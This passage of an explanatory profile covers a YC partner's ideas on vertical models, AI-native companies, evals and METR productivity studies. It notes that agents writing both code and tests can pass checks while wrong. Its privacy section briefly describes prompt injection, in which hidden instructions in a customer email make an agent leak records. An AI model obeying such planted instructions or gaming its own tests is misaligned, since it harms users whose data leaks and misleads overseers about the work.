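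Of these startups, the rule most helps those that make expensive parts for mobile robots. It leaves out fixed industrial robots, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), and those make up most of the 38,400 installations that Hu cites. Its threshold is also based on cost, so a robot can meet it and still contain cheap Chinese magnets. The case for making magnets in the US depends more on the risk that China will restrict exports again than on this rule.

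### Small models for single industries

In her other entry, "Vertical Foundation Models", Hu asks for specialized models for fields such as manufacturing, energy and biology. They should handle a new task with few or no examples, and match or beat general-purpose models while using orders of magnitude less computing power, so that a company could afford to run them on everything. Hu begins with Jev. She thinks developers liked it because it returns a decision and a probability instead of generated text, and they don't have to train a separate classifier for each task.

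Her main example is TimesFM-3, a Google model that forecasts series of numbers such as daily sales. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) confirms her description of a model that has 330 million parameters, needs no training for the particular task and produces the whole forecast in one pass. The model reads every 32 time steps as a single token, its unit of input. It marks the future steps as blanks and fills them all in together. Earlier versions predicted one stretch at a time, so errors built up.

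A rough calculation shows how large the saving can be. A model of this kind needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose that a shop has 1,024 days of sales figures, and compare TimesFM-3 with an invented general-purpose model that uses 100 billion parameters and reads each day's figure as one token:

TimesFM-3: 2 × 330 million × 32 tokens ≈ 21 billion operations

general model: 2 × 100 billion × 1,024 tokens ≈ 205 trillion operations

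The general model does nearly 10,000 times as much work just to process the history. That difference doesn't show whether the small model is as accurate. TimesFM-3 ranked first on three forecasting benchmarks, but the rivals Jain and Sen name are other forecasting models, not general-purpose ones.

TimesFM-3 is also specialized by type of data rather than by industry, since retailers, banks and hospitals can all use it. Developers can already download it, so a startup selling a general forecasting model would face much the same problem Escher would have had with Apple and Google.

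Hu thinks the hard part is finding good "verifiable rewards", which are automatic checks on a model's answers that it can learn from. Forecasts are unusually easy to check, because a model can be shown the first half of any old sales record and its prediction compared with the second half. In biology, checking a single answer may take a laboratory experiment. A startup would also need rights to the data and a clear advantage over existing specialist models.

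## The Lightcone podcast and Hu's case for AI-native companies

Besides advising founders and writing requests for startups, Hu hosts Lightcone, a YC podcast, with Tan and two other partners, Harj Taggar and Jared Friedman. YC was publishing video episodes by February 2024 and added a separate audio feed that April. Y Combinator's *Lightcone Podcast* lists 20 episodes up to New Year 2025, mostly conversations among the four hosts about AI and startups. The public transcripts are automatic and often lack reliable speaker labels, so telling Hu's views from her co-hosts' takes some care.

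### Headsets, vertical agents and tools that agents choose

The second episode, Y Combinator's *Apple Vision Pro*, was about Apple's new headset, and Hu's years in AR made her the expert among the hosts. Microsoft's earlier HoloLens used see-through lenses to add digital objects to the wearer's direct view of the room. Hu said this gave a narrow field of view, and that faster chips do little to help because the hard part is the optics. The Vision Pro films the room and shows the wearer the video, so adding an object mostly means computing pixels. To limit heat and power use, it tracks the wearer's eyes and draws in full detail only where they are looking. It also has to solve the localization problem that Escher worked on, and Hu compared its cameras and laser depth sensor to those of a self-driving car.

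Hu expected headsets to take much longer than phones to reach a mass market, with construction, engineering design and other high-end work coming first. Developers would hesitate to build apps until there were more users, and users needed apps. She also predicted a long "awkward phase" in which apps would remain flat windows because nobody yet knew how to design in three dimensions. Nearly three years later, headsets are still far less common than phones. Her caution was right, though she gave no dates or sales figures to test it against. She still encouraged founders who believed strongly in headsets to start early and build up expertise, which is risky advice if their money runs out before the market arrives. Neither of her requests for Winter 2027 is about headsets.

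In November 2024 the hosts discussed vertical AI agents, which do the work of one industry or department. Friedman forecast 300 such companies worth at least $1 billion each, about as many as had come out of software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent and use over the internet. The episode's title, Y Combinator's *Vertical AI Agents Could Be 10X Bigger Than SaaS* (2024), comes from a separate argument. Companies spend far more on employees than on software, and an agent can replace some of the employees' work as well as the software. The transcript, The Light Cone's *Exploring the Future of Vertical AI Agents*, has no speaker labels, but a co-host later credits this reasoning to Hu by name.

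Suppose, for example, that a lender pays $500,000 a year for collections software and $10 million for the people who use it. A rival software company can compete only for the $500,000. A company whose agents do half of the staff's work could charge $2.5 million, five times the software budget, and the lender would still save $2.5 million. But if several companies sell equally good agents, competition will push the price toward the cost of running them, and the lender will keep most of the savings.

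HappyRobot's valuation shows that the category can produce companies of the size Friedman had in mind, but one example is far short of 300. Hu's argument is harder to check because a valuation doesn't show whether customers pay with money they used to spend on salaries.

In Y Combinator's *The AI Agent Economy Is Here* (2026), Hu discussed how agents choose software. (The transcript labels the speakers by letter, but the other three can be identified from what they say, which leaves Hu.) Developers used to learn about tools from each other and from sites such as Stack Overflow. Now many people ask a coding agent to build something and accept the tools it picks. Hu's example was Resend, an email service from YC's Winter 2023 batch. Its founder noticed that ChatGPT had become one of the company's top three sources of new customers, and rewrote the documentation for agents, with likely questions,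 short structured answers and plenty of sample code. Hu concluded that documentation would be the "front door" for developer tools.

Tan gave a less favorable example. A coding agent had chosen an old version of Whisper, a speech-transcription model, which took an hour to transcribe an hour of video. A service from Groq was 200 times faster and ten times cheaper. Hu thought the agent had missed it because Groq's documentation was hard to parse. If she was right, agents will sometimes choose a worse product because it has better documentation, and users won't know unless they investigate, as Tan did.

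### A company as a closed loop

In *The Playbook For Building An AI Native Company*, a ten-minute talk for YC's Startup School series, Hu (2026) discusses using AI to run the company itself. Y Combinator's video of the talk is titled *How To Build A Company With AI From The Ground Up*. Hu thinks founders who use AI only to make engineers more productive are missing the larger change. She describes AI as the operating system of an AI-native company, with every process and decision passing through it.

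Hu's argument starts from control engineering. An open-loop system, like a heater on a timer, acts without checking the result, while a closed-loop system, like a heater with a thermostat, measures the result and corrects itself. Hu thinks companies have mostly run as open loops, in which people make a decision and carry it out without systematically measuring what happened. In the Stanford lecture, she added that errors in an open loop accumulate.

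A simple model shows the difference. Let *e* be the number of days by which a team's work has strayed from what customers need, *d* the new error in each planning period, and *k* the share of the existing error that the team corrects:

*e*(next) = (1 − *k*) *e* + *d*

If the team strays by two more days each period and corrects nothing (*k* = 0), it is 20 days off after ten periods. If it corrects half of the error each time (*k* = 0.5), the error levels off at *d*/*k*, or four days. If it overreacts and corrects two and a half times the error (*k* = 2.5), the error changes direction every period and keeps growing. The stability that Hu praised in closed loops therefore depends on corrections being about the right size. A loop also corrects only what the company measures, so a poorly chosen measure will lead the company to improve the wrong thing.

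AI can close the loop only if it can read what the company is doing. Hu calls this making the company "queryable". Every important action should leave a record. She tells founders to record meetings with an AI notetaker, cut down on private messages and email, put agents in the company's communication channels, and build dashboards for everything from revenue to hiring.

Her main example is sprint planning. A sprint is a short fixed period, often two weeks, for which a software team plans its work. If a team finished seven of ten planned tasks, an engineering manager might report that the sprint was 70% complete. Hu's agent can read the task list, the engineers' Slack channels, customer feedback, product plans, and recordings of sales calls and daily meetings. It might find that customers are still complaining about a bug the team thought it had fixed, and that four potential customers have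 asked for a feature among the unfinished tasks. The company already had this information, but probably nobody had seen it all together. The agent would then propose a sprint that begins with the bug and that feature, and two weeks later it would check whether the complaints had stopped.

YC has built some loops of this kind for itself. In *Inside YC's AI Playbook*, a Lightcone episode from May 2026, the hosts talked to Pete Koomen, the partner who led that work. One YC partner wrote instructions that teach an agent to describe a startup in two sentences. Other partners later held a session in which they corrected founders' attempts, and the agent used the transcript to improve its instructions. One of the speakers thought the agent had become better at this than they were. Another agent reads employees' conversations with YC's agents every night and looks for things the agents could have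 done better.

### Code, managers and spending

Hu applies the same idea to writing software, in what she calls software factories. People write a specification of what the program should do and tests that define success. Agents write the code and revise it until it passes. Her example is StrongDM, a software company whose AI team wanted to remove the need for people to write or even review code. Its agents also write the tests, guided by specifications and realistic scenarios, and work until the software meets a statistical threshold.

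A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. If the same agents write the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. StrongDM's scenarios help only if they are independent of the code and cover the cases that matter. Engineers who no longer read the code need to spend more time on those cases.

Hu said companies needed middle managers mainly to pass information up and down, and that an AI system with access to the records can do this faster. She said three roles would remain, an idea she credited to Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block. Individual contributors build and run things, and they include people in sales and support, who bring working prototypes to meetings. A directly responsible individual answers for one outcome. The AI founder keeps building and shows everyone else what the tools can do, and Hu told founders not to delegate this role.

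Managers also settle disagreements, notice when somebody is struggling and decide whom to promote. Hu leaves coaching to the AI founder, which is feasible with ten employees but much less so with 500. The plan suits the small startups she was addressing better than it suits Block.

Finally, Hu told founders to maximize their use of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, rather than headcount. She said they should accept an "uncomfortably high API bill" because it replaces a larger payroll. This makes sense as a comparison of costs, but token use is a poor target, because an agent that keeps repeating failed attempts uses more tokens than one that gets the answer right the first time.

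Hu thinks all this favors startups. An established company has to keep its product running while it changes how everyone works, although some can set up a small separate team to start afresh.

### Why people still have to read the records

At Stanford Online, Hu said the cost of producing code was heading toward zero, but people could not delegate taste, the ability to tell good work from bad. In practice, this means writing evals, repeatable tests of whether an AI system does its particular job well. A public benchmark such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, can't show whether a product is helping its users or annoying them. Hu would ask whether the agent followed instructions, got the answer right, kept the customer's trust, met the business goal and obeyed industry rules.

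In her method, a company first saves traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. People then read the traces and label the failures, which the company turns into evals. Finally, the company runs the evals repeatedly as it improves the system. Suppose a support agent promises a refund 40 days after a purchase, when the limit is 30. Someone who knows the policy has to read the conversation to recognize the mistake. After that, a computer can replay the same request on every new version of the agent and check the answer.

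Hu said there was no way to automate the judgment because users in every field want different things. Tan was more optimistic about automating part of it and described having models from several companies grade an agent's work and send it back with suggestions. The two views are compatible if people first decide what a good answer is, because otherwise the models may all approve a bad one, such as the 40-day refund.

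### Is it really ten times as much work?

In the talk, Hu said she had seen teams cut their sprint time in half and "get close to 10x more done in that time." She made much the same claim about YC's own engineers at Stanford. Ten times the work in half the time would be 20 times the weekly output. Hu did not say whether the teams counted tasks, features or lines of code, or how much they had produced before. A shorter sprint is also no achievement in itself, since teams choose how long their sprints last.

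As further evidence, she said that some startups bring in $1 million to $2 million in revenue per employee, at least ten times as much as a public company such as Salesforce, whose figure she guessed was below $100,000. Her guess was far too low. Salesforce reported about $38 billion in revenue for its 2025 fiscal year and had roughly 76,000 employees, or about $500,000 per employee. The startups therefore bring in two to four times as much per employee as Salesforce.

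The best controlled evidence on AI and programming comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed AI had sped them up, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

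Those tools are long out of date. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment and by 4% among the newcomers, and both results are compatible with no effect. But by then many developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Without such tasks, the experiment can't detect a tenfold gain even if there is one, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

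Larger gains do appear in records of everyday work. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure typically ran more than two agents at once.

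METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. People use agents where they expect them to help, and sometimes for work they would otherwise have skipped. They also do other things all day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up:

(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5

For the whole day to be ten times as productive, the coding would have to go 19 times as fast, a much larger speedup than anyone in the study achieved. If Hu's system cut meetings to one hour, coding in the other seven would still have to go about 11 times as fast. Her claim therefore depends as much on her plan to reduce coordination as on the coding agents.

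Survey estimates are also lower than Hu's. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. At the median, they reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Seven people reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Another did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work.

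None of this rules out Hu's claim, because METR measured individuals and she was talking about teams. An agent that stops a team from spending a month on an unwanted feature saves time that a study of single tasks would miss. But in METR's first trial, even experienced developers misjudged whether AI was helping them, so a team's impression that it gets ten times as much done is weak evidence. A company could test the claim by counting how many customer problems the same people solved per month before and after the change.

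### Letting agents read everything

A company that records everything also creates a large collection of private information. People may speak less openly in recorded meetings, and customers may not want their sales calls recorded. California, where YC has its office, generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. An agent that can read all the records can reveal them to an employee who shouldn't see them or to an attacker. For example, a customer's email could contain hidden instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user, an attack known as prompt injection.

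The people on YC's May 2026 episode knew they were taking a risk. YC keeps its records of companies, founders and financial transactions in one database, along with partners' notes. Friedman, who recalled feeling "a little bit like I was breaking the rules", built a tool that let agents search the database and released it quietly. It worked so well that it became central to the system. The tool can read the database but not change it, so agents can't use it to damage the records, though they could still leak them.

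Y Combinator addresses the privacy problem by letting all full-time employees see one another's conversations with the agents in a shared Slack channel. If someone looks for a colleague's private information, their coworkers can see it. The speakers said this had been reasonably effective among people who trust each other, and that employees also learned from watching how others used the agents.

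This deters a curious colleague, but it wouldn't stop an outsider with a stolen password or a malicious email. It can also make a leak worse, because a sensitive answer goes to the whole staff. Limiting each agent to the records its user is already allowed to see would reduce these risks, but would remove some of the broad access that makes Hu's sprint planner useful.

Hu did not discuss these risks in the Startup School talk. None of these talks or episodes contains a statement about AI safety, alignment or regulation that is identifiably hers.
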